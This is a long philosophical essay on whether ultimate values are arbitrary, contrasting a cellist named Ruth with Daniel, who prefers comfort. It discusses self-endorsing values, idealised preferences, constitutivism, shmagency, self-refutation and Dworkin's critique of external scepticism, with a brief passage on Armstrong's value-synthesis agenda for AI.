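Trammell's result shows that an endless series of standards can lead to a definite answer under certain conditions. People who think that acts can only be ranked, and that it means nothing to call one *twice* as choiceworthy as another, cannot use it. Trammell would also need some other kind of reason to persuade someone who is unsure whether to accept the conditions.

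The result is also of limited use to Ruth. People who are uncertain between two theories think that one of them may be correct, and they start with some confidence in each. Ruth already knows what she prefers and wants to know whether anything supports it. A proof that her opinions will converge does not show whether the opinions she started with had any support.

### Values that support themselves

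A value system can also end the regress if it is self-endorsing, meaning that it counts as good by its own standards. Ruth might value mastery and also think that people who value mastery have the best values. If someone asks what supports her standard, she can apply it again and get the same answer.

Lewis studied something similar in *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971). An inductive method is a way of using evidence to form expectations about what has not yet been observed. Lewis called a method immodest if using it leads to the estimate that no rival is more accurate. He thought nobody could fully trust a method without this feature, and compared such a method to a consumer magazine that recommends a different consumer magazine.

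But rival methods can all be immodest. Suppose one forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, another thinks there is a 40% chance, and they agree to measure accuracy by squared error. A forecast of $q$ is then penalised by $(1-q)^2$ if it rains and $q^2$ if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the chance of rain is $p$ expects a penalty of

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2$$

The expected penalty is lowest when $q = p$, so both forecasters expect their own forecast to do best. The first expects a penalty of 0.21 for herself and 0.30 for her rival. The second expects 0.24 for himself and 0.33 for her. We can't tell which of them to trust from their confidence in themselves, but we probably can after comparing their forecasts with a few months of weather. If premise 2 is true, Ruth and Daniel have no similar test.

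The philosopher Robert Nozick discussed a similar way of ending a chain of explanations in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). He called a principle self-subsuming if it applies to itself. He thought that such a principle might explain its own truth, so the chain need not end in an unexplained fact. But a self-subsuming principle can still be false, like the first sentence on Yudkowsky's sheet of paper.

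Principles about how to live can support themselves just as easily. Ruth might adopt the principle "Live by whichever principle is hardest to live by", and find that none is harder. Daniel might adopt "Live by whichever principle is most comfortable to live by", and find that none is more comfortable. Each principle meets its own standard but not the other's.

Self-endorsement is still useful as a minimum requirement. If a man's only ultimate value is to obey his father, and his father tells him to stop living that way, he cannot consistently continue. The requirement excludes his value system without appeal to a rival one. But it allows Ruth's and Daniel's value systems, and much worse ones, such as that of Gibbard's Caligula.

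### Putting one person's values together

Meta-preferences may be more useful for the more modest task of sorting out what one person values. Stuart Armstrong (2019) proposed a way to do this in *Research Agenda v0.9*, which aimed to turn a person's messy preferences into a single utility function that an AI system could safely act on.

Armstrong began with partial preferences, his term for limited judgements that one situation is better than another with the rest held fixed. His procedure weights and combines these judgements, and the person's meta-preferences help adjust the weights and settle conflicts. Suppose Ruth looks down on people who like pop music and wishes she didn't. Her meta-preference is a reason to give the snobbery less weight in an account of her values, even if the snobbery often affects her behaviour.

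Watson's objection is much weaker here, because Armstrong does not need meta-preferences to have authority just because they are higher-order. They are further evidence about what matters to Ruth, and it would be strange to describe her values while ignoring what she wishes she valued. Armstrong also aimed for an adequate result rather than a uniquely correct one, and accepted that the person's own preferences do not settle every choice in the procedure.

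Some of those choices greatly affect the result, as with the rows in the shares example. Ruth may be strongly snobbish and only faintly ashamed of it, and the designer of the procedure has to decide how much a faint meta-preference can reduce a strong preference. Ruth may have a view about this, but it would be another meta-preference, and the designer would have to decide how much weight to give it. In practice, the designer has to end the regress at some point. Even a perfect procedure would give one utility function for Ruth and another for Daniel, without favouring either.

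*The Specification Trap* (2025), a paper on whether people can align AI systems by specifying values for them, argues that anyone who uses meta-preferences to decide which preferences should count has to say why those meta-preferences should count. According to the paper, the resulting regress either ends arbitrarily or never ends.

The second half of the dilemma is less damaging than it seems, since Trammell shows that a regress with no last step can still lead to a definite answer. The first half is also unconvincing if "arbitrarily" means for no reason at all. Frankfurt's comparison with sums shows that a person can have a good reason to stop asking, which is that she expects the same answer every time. But Daniel can have that reason too, so it does not favour Ruth's end over his. To show that hers is better, Ruth would need a standard that Daniel is committed to whatever he prefers.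 Constitutivists such as Korsgaard think he is committed to one simply because he acts.

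## Whether reflection or agency leads everyone to the same values

Like constitutivists, some other philosophers look for a standard that binds Daniel whatever he now prefers. They think that he and Ruth would want the same things if they both knew all the facts and thought clearly. If so, the wide range of values that survival permits is open only to people who are ignorant or confused, and the argument for arbitrariness fails at its unstated step.

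### Preferences under ideal conditions

A person's idealised preferences are what she would want under improved conditions, such as full information and clear thinking. Many philosophers define value in terms of these preferences, so that something is valuable for a person if, and because, she would want it for its own sake under those conditions.

Carlsmith gives the example of Alfred, who wants his new puppy, Doggo, to be happy. Doggo is really a robot with no feelings, built by aliens. If Alfred knew this, he would stop caring about Doggo's happiness. On the definition, he is therefore mistaken about what is valuable for him, even though only his own attitudes make anything valuable for him.

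The words "and because" separate this definition from realism. A realist could agree that a perfectly informed person would want whatever is valuable, since she would notice its value. Her wanting it would then be a sign of its value. On the definition, her wanting it *makes* it valuable, and it has no further value for her to notice. People would therefore share the same ultimate ends if their idealised preferences all agreed, even though no truth about value would hold regardless of their attitudes. If those preferences disagreed, different things would be valuable for different people.

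### Smith and Lewis on whether rational people would agree

The philosopher Michael Smith argued for agreement in the same 1989 symposium in which Lewis presented his theory of value. On Smith's account of moral rightness, an act is right if the person would want to do it after deliberating according to certain principles of reason. One of his examples is the principle that if someone is in pain and you can relieve it, doing so is desirable, at least as far as that goes. If the principle is valid, a man who accepts that he could easily relieve a stranger's pain but sees nothing desirable in doing so is reasoning badly. All rational creatures who reasoned according to it would want to help.

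Smith's case for this view of morality began with an example from Philippa Foot, who compared moral people to the citizens of Leningrad. They defended their city through a siege without supposing that reason required anyone to love Leningrad, and Foot thought people could fight for justice in the same spirit. Smith thought the comparison failed. Someone from Leningrad can happily admit that she would have loved Berlin if she had grown up there, and it would be absurd for her to disapprove of a Berliner for loving Berlin. But people who care about justice disapprove of a man who cares only about himself, and they think he is making a mistake. If they came to believe that only their upbringing explained the difference, Smith argued, they would be right to panic, because their disapproval would be just as absurd as disapproving of the Berliner.

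Smith thought a concern for justice could be contingent without being arbitrary. A woman's concern for justice may be contingent, because it is contingent that she is rational at all, but it is not arbitrary if reason requires her to care.

The example is good evidence of how people think about justice, which is all Smith claimed for it. He accepted that there might be no valid principles of the kind he described. In that case every judgement that an act is right would strictly be false, unless people revised what they meant by "right". He also left room for taste, and thought that two people who disagree about whether Turner was a better painter than Pollock can often accept that neither is mistaken. The disagreement between Ruth and Daniel looks more like this than like a disagreement about justice. Rational people might all want to relieve a stranger's pain and still want to spend a free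 evening very differently.

Lewis defined values as what "we" would be disposed to value under ideal conditions, so he had to specify who "we" are. Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, explains that the ideal conditions involve becoming acquainted with the thing in imagination, and that "we" may cover more or fewer people, depending on how widely the disposition is shared. In the extreme case, a person who calls something valuable speaks only for herself. Suppose Ruth and people like her would value playing well after imagining it as fully as they could, but Daniel and people like him would not, even after imagining it just as fully. On Lewis's theory, Ruth could truly call it a value when speaking for her group, and Daniel could truly deny this when speaking for his.

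This seems to make values depend too much on what people happen to be like. Lewis denied that, on his theory, different things would have been values if we had been differently disposed, but he admitted that the theory "comes too close for comfort". A defender can avoid the implication by always judging by the dispositions people *actually* have. Cruelty would then still have been bad in a world where everyone valued it, because we judge that world by our own dispositions. But the people in that world could judge us by theirs. Smith considered a similar answer about a person's dislike of injustice and thought it did not make the dislike any less arbitrary.

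Lewis also objected to Smith's approach. He thought that calling the disposition to value the right things a part of "rationality" would not help, and regarded it as juggling terms. If two men know the same facts, make the same inferences and imagine the same scenes, but only one of them wants to help the stranger, it is hard to see what we learn about the other by calling him irrational. Smith could reply that we have to rely on logic even to show what is wrong with someone who rejects a simple rule of logic. That is true, but the fact that logic also lacks an outside defence is not enough to support a principle about helping strangers.

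### Which kind of reflection counts

Lewis's theory, like any theory that defines value by idealised preferences, depends on which conditions are ideal. Someone could presumably brainwash Ruth into wanting above all to eat bricks, but few people would say that this made eating bricks valuable for her. Carlsmith's main objection is that there is no neutral way to distinguish the ideal procedures from procedures like brainwashing. If idealised preferences make things valuable, then what is valuable depends on which procedure is ideal. So we cannot identify the ideal procedure by whether it leads people to what is valuable, the way we can identify an ideal judge of the time by whether their judgements match the actual time.

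Carlsmith also imagines a harder case than brainwashing, in which a novel with no falsehoods or errors of logic regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert him too. If he read it, he would think it had shown him the truth, but for now he may regard it as a kind of brainwashing. Whether selfishness is valuable for him may depend on whether the ideal procedure includes reading the novel.

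The most attractive answer is that the ideal procedure gives people full information, so that the world has nothing left to teach them. Carlsmith thinks that anyone who had full information would be more like a god than a well-read human. He imagines a version of himself with a galaxy-sized brain who wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. This being says that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake, but can explain the attraction of the lights only by a vague comparison with abstract jazz. Carlsmith cannot tell whether his successor has discovered something precious or has simply become an alien. He points out that few people deciding whether to put down their dog would defer to a being that had started as the dog and grown a galaxy-sized brain.

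Full information might also lead the same person to different values, depending on the order in which she learned it. Suppose Ruth divides a total weight of 1 equally between mastery and comfort. One book moves mastery's weight halfway to 1, and another moves it halfway to 0. If she reads the book in favour of mastery first, the weight rises to 0.75 and then falls to 0.375, so she prefers comfort. If she reads it second, the weight falls to 0.25 and then rises to 0.625, so she prefers mastery. Even if she keeps rereading the two books in turn, the weight settles into a cycle between about 0.33 and 0.67, and her preference still depends on which book she read last.

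An ideal reader would still have to decide how much weight each book deserved, even if, as a defender could say, she would keep both in mind and correct for the order. As Carlsmith observes, anyone who agrees with Hume that facts do not tell us what to want for its own sake should not expect a complete set of facts to do so.

Ruth might instead use whatever procedure she now endorses. But she may be torn between several, and telling her to use the best one doesn't help her choose. And if her present opinion settles which procedure is right, she can never be wrong about it, although she can be wrong about everything else. Carlsmith thinks people do change their minds about which procedure to use. Someone who learns that her favourite method of reflection would lead her to give up something she loves may reject the method instead.

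Choosing the procedure that Ruth would endorse after ideal reflection is no better, because we would first have to know which reflection is ideal. Requiring only that people approve of a procedure after going through it is as easy to satisfy as requiring that a value system endorse itself. Someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips could be grateful for the brainwashing. There is also no obvious point at which to stop improving a procedure. If ten copies of Ruth thought about a question for a thousand years, we could still ask what a hundred copies would think after a billion years.

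Carlsmith accepts that the various procedures might all lead to similar values, and that some vagueness does no harm. Some men are clearly bald, even though nobody can say exactly how much hair a man must lose to be bald. Very few of the people Ruth could become through reflection would want to eat as many bricks as possible, so she can reasonably set that goal aside. But this helps only where most of her possible selves agree. Carlsmith concludes that where they disagree, a person may defer to some of them, but she has to decide for herself to do so.

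### Evidence from philosophers and from nations

Nobody has observed ideal reflection, so any evidence about where it leads must be indirect. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith thought there was some reason for optimism because moral arguments tend to produce agreement. People once disagreed bitterly about slavery, and hardly anyone now defends it. Good arguments might explain that change, but it might also have happened because the opponents of slavery gained power and brought up their children to agree with them.

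Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman studied people who reflect on moral questions for a living. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), they compared 324 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, 753 people with graduate degrees in other subjects and 1,389 people outside academic life. Everyone judged pairs of imaginary cases in an online questionnaire that varied the order of the cases. In one pair, a person can save five people from a runaway vehicle, in one case by pushing a man into its path and in the other by flipping a switch that diverts it towards someone else.

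People usually think it is worse to push the man than to flip the switch. But those who had just considered pushing him tended to judge flipping the switch more harshly than those who considered the switch first. The order affected the philosophers about as much as it affected everyone else. It also influenced which general principles they accepted afterwards, including the doctrine of double effect, which distinguishes harm someone intends from harm they merely foresee.

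A second study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), tested whether the effect of order would shrink if people didn't answer in a hurry. Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants pause and asked them to think about other versions of the case and other ways of describing it. This did not noticeably reduce the effect. The effect was also no smaller among philosophers who said they had already had a stable opinion on the issue, or who claimed expertise on it.

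These results are a problem for anyone who expects training to lead people steadily towards a single answer, but they are weaker evidence about ideal reflection. Pausing briefly during a questionnaire is very different from considering every argument. A philosopher who learned that the order of two cases had influenced her would probably try to correct for it, and the studies do not show that she would fail if she had unlimited time. She could also justify the correction fairly easily by her own standards, because hardly anyone thinks the order of the cases matters morally. It is less clear what Ruth should correct for. She encountered the cello before any rival to it, but she does not regard this as a distortion.

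Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev examined a much longer period in *Worldwide Divergence of Values* (2024), using answers that 406,185 people in 76 countries gave to the World Values Survey between 1981 and 2022. The survey repeatedly asks about topics such as religion, divorce, homosexuality and what children should learn at home. If education, trade and contact with foreigners led people to the same values, the countries' answers should have become more alike.

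Jackson and Medvedev found that countries' values became less alike on average. The differences grew most on values to do with tolerance and self-expression, and especially between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. Countries with similar incomes tended to have similar values throughout, but the values of neighbouring countries became more alike over time.

This counts against the idea that modern life alone will soon produce agreement, but the survey did not measure reflection. A country's average answers can change because of a war, a religious revival or a rise in incomes, without anyone thinking more clearly. Many of the questions also concern means as much as ends. For example, parents may want obedient children because they think obedience will keep the children safe.

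Forty years of divergence is also compatible with eventual agreement. If acceptance of divorce rises from 20% to 80% in two countries, but starts rising thirty years later in one of them, the gap between them will grow and then close. Convergence would have been equally hard to interpret, because people can come to share values by watching the same television programmes. But the survey does rule out the argument that we can already see values converging.

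### Korsgaard's regress

Constitutivists argue that Daniel is already committed to certain standards because he acts for reasons, so they do not have to predict what anyone would want after ideal reflection. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Korsgaard used a regress to argue that everyone who acts is committed to valuing humanity. Applied to Ruth, the regress goes roughly as follows.

1. Ruth wants to practise this evening. Unlike a dog that wants to chase a ball, she can step back from her desire and ask whether it gives her a reason.
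2. To answer, she needs some principle that she endorses, and she finds it in what Korsgaard called a practical identity. This is a description under which she values herself and finds her life worth living, such as being a cellist, a nurse or Daniel's sister.
3. She can also step back from being a cellist and ask why she should go on being one. After all, she might easily have had a different practical identity.
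4. But she needs *some* practical identity, since without one she would have no reason to do anything. She has this need because she is human, which for Korsgaard means a reflective animal that cannot act without reasons.
5. Her reason for living up to any of her particular identities therefore comes from her humanity. So if she takes herself to have reasons at all, she must value her humanity.
6. Other people's humanity matters in the same way, so she must value theirs too.

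If this argument works, the regress ends at Ruth's humanity, which she cannot sensibly give up. She could sell her cello and leave nursing, but she would need a reason to do either, and she would be relying on her humanity again in looking for one.

The first serious difficulty is with the fifth step. A man who needs glasses because he is short-sighted can value the glasses without valuing being short-sighted. Similarly, Ruth might need a practical identity because she is human, and value that identity without valuing being human. Korsgaard thought Ruth's case was different. In her view, Ruth's ends have value only because Ruth endorses them, so Ruth must regard herself as able to make things valuable. But Ruth might be able to make things valuable without being valuable herself, just as a registrar can marry a couple without being married.

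The sixth step has to show why someone who values his own humanity must value everyone else's. Korsgaard argued that reasons are public, much as the meanings of words are. If a man is tormenting a stranger and she cries out for him to stop, he cannot hear her words as mere noise. He will understand that he would object if someone did the same to him, and that she has a reason for wanting him to stop. But Gibbard's Caligula could understand this without thinking that her reason is also a reason for him, just as a chess player can see why her opponent needs to save his queen without thinking that she has a reason to spare it.

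G. A. Cohen, in a reply published in the same book, showed how much depends on these last steps. He imagined a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour and would feel he had betrayed himself if he failed to carry out a killing. The first two steps seem to give him a reason to kill. Korsgaard accepted that the Mafioso was in a sense under an obligation, but said that if he kept reflecting, he would find that his role conflicts with the value of humanity and would have to give up the role. Only someone who accepts steps 5 and 6 has a reason to expect this.

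Even if Korsgaard's argument succeeded completely, it would leave Ruth's and Daniel's values much as they were. Both can respect other people's humanity while one plays Bach and the other lives in comfort. She would not have considered this a failure, since she thought most practical identities are contingent. Her argument is meant to exclude Caligula and the Mafioso, which would be a considerable achievement.

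### Agents and shmagents

Korsgaard later put more weight on the idea that people unify themselves as agents when they act. Velleman thinks agents aim to understand what they are doing. In *Shmagency revisited*, Enoch (2011) attributed constitutivism's growing popularity mostly to them, although he thought the whole approach was a mistake.

Constitutivists often start from an analogy with games such as chess. Someone who moves her bishop like a knight whenever it suits her has stopped playing chess, rather than merely playing it badly. If some standards are related to action as the rules are to chess, nobody can act while ignoring them completely. Constitutivists hope this explains why the standards apply to people regardless of what they want.

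In *Agency, shmagency*, Enoch (2006) objected that the rules of agency matter only to someone who has a reason to be an agent, just as the rules of chess matter only to someone who has a reason to play. He imagined a "shmagent", who is very like an agent but lacks whatever aim is supposed to be essential to agency. If Korsgaard tells the shmagent that his movements do not count as actions unless he aims to unify himself, he can answer, "Classify my bodily movements and indeed me as you like," and be content with "shmactions". To show that he is missing something, Korsgaard would need to give him a reason to be an agent, which the rules of agency cannot supply.

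Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replied that agency differs from chess in two ways. First, it includes every other activity. A person who plays chess, gives it up or wonders whether to take up bridge is acting throughout. Second, she can stop playing chess to decide whether it is worthwhile, but she cannot leave agency to decide whether agency is worthwhile, because asking for reasons and weighing them are part of what Ferrero means by agency. Even someone considering suicide exercises agency in looking for a reason, and would exercise it again in acting on one.

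On this view, Enoch's shmagent cannot be a real opponent. If he challenges Korsgaard and waits for her answer, he is asking for reasons, so he is an agent. If he is indifferent to reasons, his words are no more a challenge than they would be if a parrot recited them.

Enoch had anticipated part of this reply. The shmagent might concede that he cannot leave the game of agency but insist on playing it without accepting its aims as his own. People do play chess this way, for example when someone is holding a gun to their heads. Ferrero answered that a man who only pretends to play chess is still acting in earnest, because he is trying to avoid being shot. If he tried to pretend to be an agent, he would be doing that for a reason too.

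Ferrero's reply works against a shmagent who tries to argue from outside agency. It is less effective against someone who agrees that he acts for reasons but doubts Korsgaard's or Velleman's account of what this involves. Ferrero accepts this, since he defends the general strategy and not any particular account of what agents must aim at. The doubter could be an agent in Ferrero's broad sense, deliberate carefully and still see no need to unify himself.

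### Whether an inescapable standard is justified

Even if a constitutivist found an aim that every agent must have, Daniel could still ask why that makes the aim good. A man who cannot help suspecting everyone he meets does not thereby have a reason to be suspicious. His case differs from Daniel's because he could hope that treatment would change him, and he can judge his suspicion by standards that do not depend on it, whereas Daniel would have to use the very aim he was judging. But Daniel's inability to judge the aim independently would not give him a reason to approve of it.

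Ferrero compares the constitutivist's strategy to arguments against people who doubt that there is an external world. Barry Stroud objected that such arguments seem to show at most that we cannot think without believing certain things, which leaves open whether those things are true. Ferrero suspects that reasons for action may be different, and in any case he thinks it is quite an achievement to show that no rational person could adopt a particular doubt. He also admits that his argument does not guarantee that people have a reason to be agents. Anyone who asks whether they do must answer by the standards of agency, but the answer could in principle be no.

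Other constitutivists deny that they need to show that anyone has a further reason to be an agent. Paakkunainen (2018), in *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism*, argues that the nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even if nobody had such a reason. In a roughly similar way, someone picked by lot for a jury may have had no reason to want to be a juror, but once she is one, she has a reason to listen to the evidence. Enoch could answer that her reason comes from the importance of a fair trial, not simply from being a juror, since a juror at a show trial might have no reason to do the job well.

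In *The Shmagency Question* (2015), Silverstein also argues that philosophers have overestimated Enoch's objection. He thinks both sides have misunderstood where agency's standard gets its authority, and that this authority does not depend on agency being able to justify itself. This is a promising way out of the circle, since passing its own test does not make a standard seem more trustworthy. But a constitutivist who accepts this view has to explain what else gives the standard its authority, and can no longer rely only on the fact that Daniel cannot escape it.

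Making an aim inescapable also tends to make it less demanding. Nearly everyone plausibly has Velleman's aim of self-understanding whenever they act, because people rarely do things that make no sense to them. But according to Ferrero, Velleman accepts that some people make sense of themselves by seeing their lives as a story and others by looking for psychological causes, and that the choice between these may be arbitrary. Ferrero does not think this makes agency optional, and he seems to be right. But people with different values can understand themselves equally well, as Ruth does when she turns down a better-paid job to keep her evenings with the cello, and as Daniel would if he took it.

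## Whether the claim that no objective criterion exists undermines itself

People who argue that ultimate values are arbitrary claim that no objective criterion exists for choosing between them, meaning that no standard ranks them independently of what people already care about. Some critics respond, with an argument like the constitutivists', that this claim undermines itself, because anyone who accepts it loses the grounds for accepting or asserting it.

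Critics make at least five different complaints. Some are much better than others, partly because a claim can refute itself in more than one way.

### Kinds of self-refutation

The philosopher J. L. Mackie distinguished these ways in *Self-Refutation* (1964). Brandon (1982) explains Mackie's results with simple examples in *Quantifiers and the Pursuit of Truth*. A man who shouts "I'm not shouting" refutes himself, but only because he shouts it. If he wrote the same words on a card without shouting, they would be true. Mackie called this pragmatic self-refutation.

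By contrast, "John knows that John knows nothing" cannot be true however anyone expresses it, because if John knew that he knew nothing, he would know at least one thing. "There are no truths" cannot be true either, since if it were true, it would itself be a truth. Mackie called such cases absolute self-refutation.

He was most interested in claims that may well be true but that a particular person cannot coherently assert in any way at all. One example is "I believe nothing". Let $a(p)$ mean that Ruth coherently asserts $p$, and let $B(p)$ mean that she believes $p$. Mackie assumed that anyone who coherently asserts something is also committed to asserting that she believes it, so that $a(p)$ entails $a(B(p))$. Now suppose that Ruth could coherently assert that she believes nothing:

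$$a(\neg\exists p\,B(p))$$

She would then also be asserting that she believes *that*:

$$a\big(B(\neg\exists p\,B(p))\big)$$

If someone asserts that she believes nothing, and believes it, then she believes something, which contradicts her assertion. Mackie called this operational self-refutation. It does not show that the claim is false. For example, Descartes could never coherently assert that he was not thinking, but he has presumably not been thinking since he died in 1650.

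The legal philosopher John Finnis used this idea to defend truth as a value. He argued that people who seriously assert something must think it worth asserting because it is true, and so must think that truth is worth pursuing. Anyone who asserts that truth is *not* worth pursuing would then have inconsistent beliefs. Brandon agreed that serious assertion involves caring about truth to some extent, but he thought Finnis had generalized from some truths to all of them. A man arguing about who scored the winning goal has to care whether he is right about the goal, but not how many blades of grass were on the pitch.

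Even Brandon's weaker conclusion rules out the extreme position that no truth is worth caring about, because nobody can coherently assert it. But people who think ultimate values are arbitrary need not hold that position, since they can care a great deal about truth while denying that any independent standard ranks it above comfort.

### Whether the claim contradicts itself

The claim that no objective criterion exists is about criteria and is not itself a criterion, so the simplest objection, that it is an example of what it denies, fails. Ruth could not use the claim to choose between the cello and a comfortable life, because it gives her no way to rank them. The claim can also be objectively true without contradiction, since it denies only that there are objective standards for ranking ends, not that there are objective truths.

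Some broader claims do apply to themselves. Philosophy Now's *Theories That Refute Themselves* gives the example "one shouldn't make value judgments", which is a value judgement, and compares it to "nothing is true". The two differ slightly in Mackie's terms. "Nothing is true" cannot be true. The rule against value judgements is more like "Nobody should ever speak", which might be a correct rule even though anyone who says it aloud disobeys it.

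The claim that every opinion is arbitrary also applies to itself. If it is true, nobody has a reason to accept it rather than reject it. To avoid this, a defender has to limit the claim to ultimate ends and explain why opinions about arbitrariness are not arbitrary in the same way.

### Whether it fails its own test

The argument for arbitrariness starts from the premise that a standard is non-arbitrary only if something independent of it can count for or against it. If "something independent" means feedback from events, such as a thermometer reading, then the premise is arbitrary by its own standard, because no such feedback could count for or against it.

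The logical positivists, a group of philosophers active in the 1920s and 1930s, faced the same problem. According to their verification principle, a statement that is not true by definition has meaning only if observations could count for or against it. Critics pointed out that the principle did not seem to be true by definition, and that no observation seemed to count for or against it.

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a related objection to Harman, who thought that a belief needs support from what best explains why people hold it. In *Objectivity and Truth* (1996), Dworkin replied that this test suits beliefs about physical objects because such objects can affect our senses. If the test applied to every subject, he argued, no philosophical belief would be reliable, including the belief that the test applies to every subject.

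One way out is to treat the premise as a definition, which needs no test. The British positivist A. J. Ayer eventually took this view of the verification principle, and a defender of the argument could define "arbitrary" as "not open to testing by events". But then calling Ruth's love of the suites arbitrary means only that no event can test it. She could agree and still think she has a reason to prefer playing them to living in comfort.

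The defender might instead say that the premise applies only to ends. This avoids the contradiction, but it looks like special pleading unless he can explain why ends need feedback but principles about what counts as support do not.

A better defence uses examples, such as the ruler measured against itself and the villagers who test their rule about handshakes by applying it again. These examples give a reason to accept the premise without relying on it. So the premise passes its own test if "something independent" includes arguments and examples as well as events.

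But Ruth can use arguments and examples to examine her ends, as Rawls recommended. The second premise is only that *events* cannot count against ultimate ends. Unless the defender also shows that arguments and examples cannot count against them, the conclusion does not follow. He could say that Ruth's judgements about examples are not independent, because they come from the values she is trying to test. That is often true, but our judgements about rulers and villagers come from our existing views about good evidence in much the same way.

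The ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus suggested another answer when he compared sceptical arguments to purgative drugs, which leave the body along with whatever they expel. In this spirit, someone might use the premise only against people who already accept it. If a man dismisses astrology because no event could count against it, we can fairly ask him what event could count against his love of money. He may then have to give up either his standard or his confidence in his values. But this gives no reason to doubt Ruth's values if she never accepted the standard.

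### Whether it removes the reasons for believing it

To persuade Ruth on the merits that no independent standard favours her end, Daniel has to give her reasons to believe it. But a reason for belief seems as normative as a reason for action, since it concerns what someone ought to believe. Ruth might wonder what makes it correct to follow Daniel's evidence if nothing makes any end correct.

The American philosopher Terence Cuneo developed this worry in *The Normative Web* (2007). He argued against error theorists, the best known of whom was Mackie. They think that moral judgements attribute properties such as wrongness to acts, but that nothing has these properties, so all such judgements are false. Cuneo argued that facts about what people have reason to believe share the features that make moral facts seem suspicious.

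If so, an error theorist should deny both kinds of fact. If he then says that there are reasons to believe his theory, he contradicts it. If he says there are none, nobody makes a rational mistake by rejecting his theory, which makes it what Cuneo called "polemically toothless". Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Normative Web* reports that Cuneo thought it self-defeating to reject all norms for belief, a position the review describes as the counterpart of a moral error theory.

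The obvious reply is that beliefs, unlike ends, aim at truth. To believe something is to take it to be true, so evidence bears on every belief. When people say that Ruth has a reason to believe the journey takes an hour, they may mean only that her evidence makes this likely. Nothing comparable to evidence favors her choosing the cello over comfort as an end.

But someone can aim at the truth and still not know how to reason. The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this with an invented colour word. Suppose we call an emerald "grue" if someone examines it before 2030 and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. A jeweller who wants only to be right about emeralds first examined in 2031 still has to decide whether to expect green or blue ones. Nearly everyone thinks expecting blue ones would be unreasonable,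 but her wish to be right does not explain why.

The miners will at least find out in 2031 whether they were right. The argument for arbitrariness relies on this difference between beliefs and values, and the difference is real. But nothing that happens in 2031 will show whether Daniel is right that ultimate ends are arbitrary. His claim is philosophical, so people have to assess the reasons for and against it without waiting for events to settle the matter.

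The error theorist Jonas Olson exempts only some reasons for belief from his theory. *Why Jonas Olson Cannot Believe the Error Theory Either* (2016) quotes his view that a plausible moral error theory "must be an error theory about all irreducible normativity". A reason is irreducibly normative if it does not consist of some other kind of fact, such as a fact about rules or about what someone wants. A chess player's reason not to move her bishop like a knight is reducible, because it consists only of the fact that the rules forbid the move. Olson can accept reducible reasons for belief.

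He can also say that his arguments show the theory to be true, whether or not anyone has an irreducible reason to believe it. Someone who rejected the theory would then have a false belief, even if she had violated no requirement to believe what is true. This reply greatly weakens Cuneo's complaint.

Critics reply that people talk about belief as if it involved more than rules. We would criticise a juror who ignored the evidence even if he did not care about the truth and had never agreed to any rules of evidence. Error theorists use similar facts about how people talk to show that people claim a special authority for their moral judgements. If Olson accepts that conclusion about morality, he will find it hard to reject the same conclusion about belief.

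### A theory that may be true although nobody can believe it

In *Unbelievable Errors*, Streumer (2017) defends the more extreme view, an error theory about all normative judgements, including judgements about reasons for belief, and argues that nobody can believe it. In a post on Oxford University Press' blog, *Are there true philosophical theories that we cannot believe?*, he sets out the argument roughly as follows.

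1. Nobody can hold a belief while explicitly thinking that there is no reason whatsoever for it.
2. The theory entails that there is no reason to believe anything, including the theory.
3. Anyone who understands the theory well enough to believe it knows this.
4. So nobody can believe the theory.

Streumer does not see this as a problem for the theory, because a theory can be true even if nobody can believe it. He admits that he cannot sincerely say the theory is true, and says instead that the arguments against its rivals together *seem* to show that it is. His position resembles operational self-refutation, but the obstacle he describes comes from human psychology rather than the logic of assertion.

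The first step is doubtful, because a man with an obsessive disorder may be convinced that he left the stove on even though he has just checked it and knows he has no reason to think so. In *We can believe the Error Theory*, Lillehammer and Möller (2015) also thought this step too strong. They suggested an improvement to the argument but concluded that people can believe the theory after all. One objection to the theory itself is that it implies, for example, that torture is not wrong. Streumer answers that such implications seem absurd only because we cannot believe the theory. *Error Theory, Unbelievability and the Normative Objection* argues that this answer fails even if we cannot believe the theory.

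Streumer is right that a true theory might be unbelievable. But if his theory is true, nobody has a reason to believe it, so if anyone does have a reason to believe it, it is false. Daniel wants to give Ruth reasons, so the theory is a poor model for him. He would do better to accept that there are reasons for belief and deny only that there are reasons favouring one ultimate end over another. He would then have to explain why the two cases differ, and the grue example shows that he cannot just say that belief aims at truth.

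### Whether it is a position within ethics

Dworkin thought that anyone who denies that any value is correct has taken a side in ethics. He imagined people arguing about whether a woman may have an abortion because the fetus has a serious abnormality. One thinks abortion is forbidden in such a case, another thinks it is required, and a third thinks it is permissible but not required. The third view is between the other two, but it also takes a side, because it implies that both are mistaken and that nobody should interfere on moral grounds.

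A fourth person then says that all three are wrong because moral judgements cannot be true or false. Dworkin argued that this sceptic also takes a side. Like the person who thinks abortion is permissible, she thinks it is a mistake to oppose or demand an abortion on moral grounds, so in practice the two agree.

Dworkin objected to what he called external scepticism, whose defenders claim to judge all values without relying on any of them, using only a theory of what the universe contains or how people gain knowledge. He had no objection to internal scepticism, which relies on one value to reject others. For example, some people think that no sexual act is wrong in itself because only suffering is bad in itself. Even the thought that nothing is wrong if there is no God depends on the moral view that only a divine will could make something wrong.

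He did not think there was any such position to occupy. Suppose someone says that slavery is wrong, and adds that it is *objectively* wrong. According to Dworkin, she probably means that it would be wrong even if nobody thought so. This is a moral claim, and so is its denial. She does not mean that the universe contains special moral particles that affect our brains. (Dworkin called these imaginary particles "morons".)

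In *Truth in Morals*, a chapter of a later book, Dworkin extended the argument to questions about how to live. He regarded the conclusion that nothing is ever the best thing to do as one more answer to the question of what to do, needing as much support as any other. A person can be uncertain without an argument, but she needs one to conclude that there is no right answer. So Daniel cannot assume that neither end is better merely because Ruth has failed to show that hers is.

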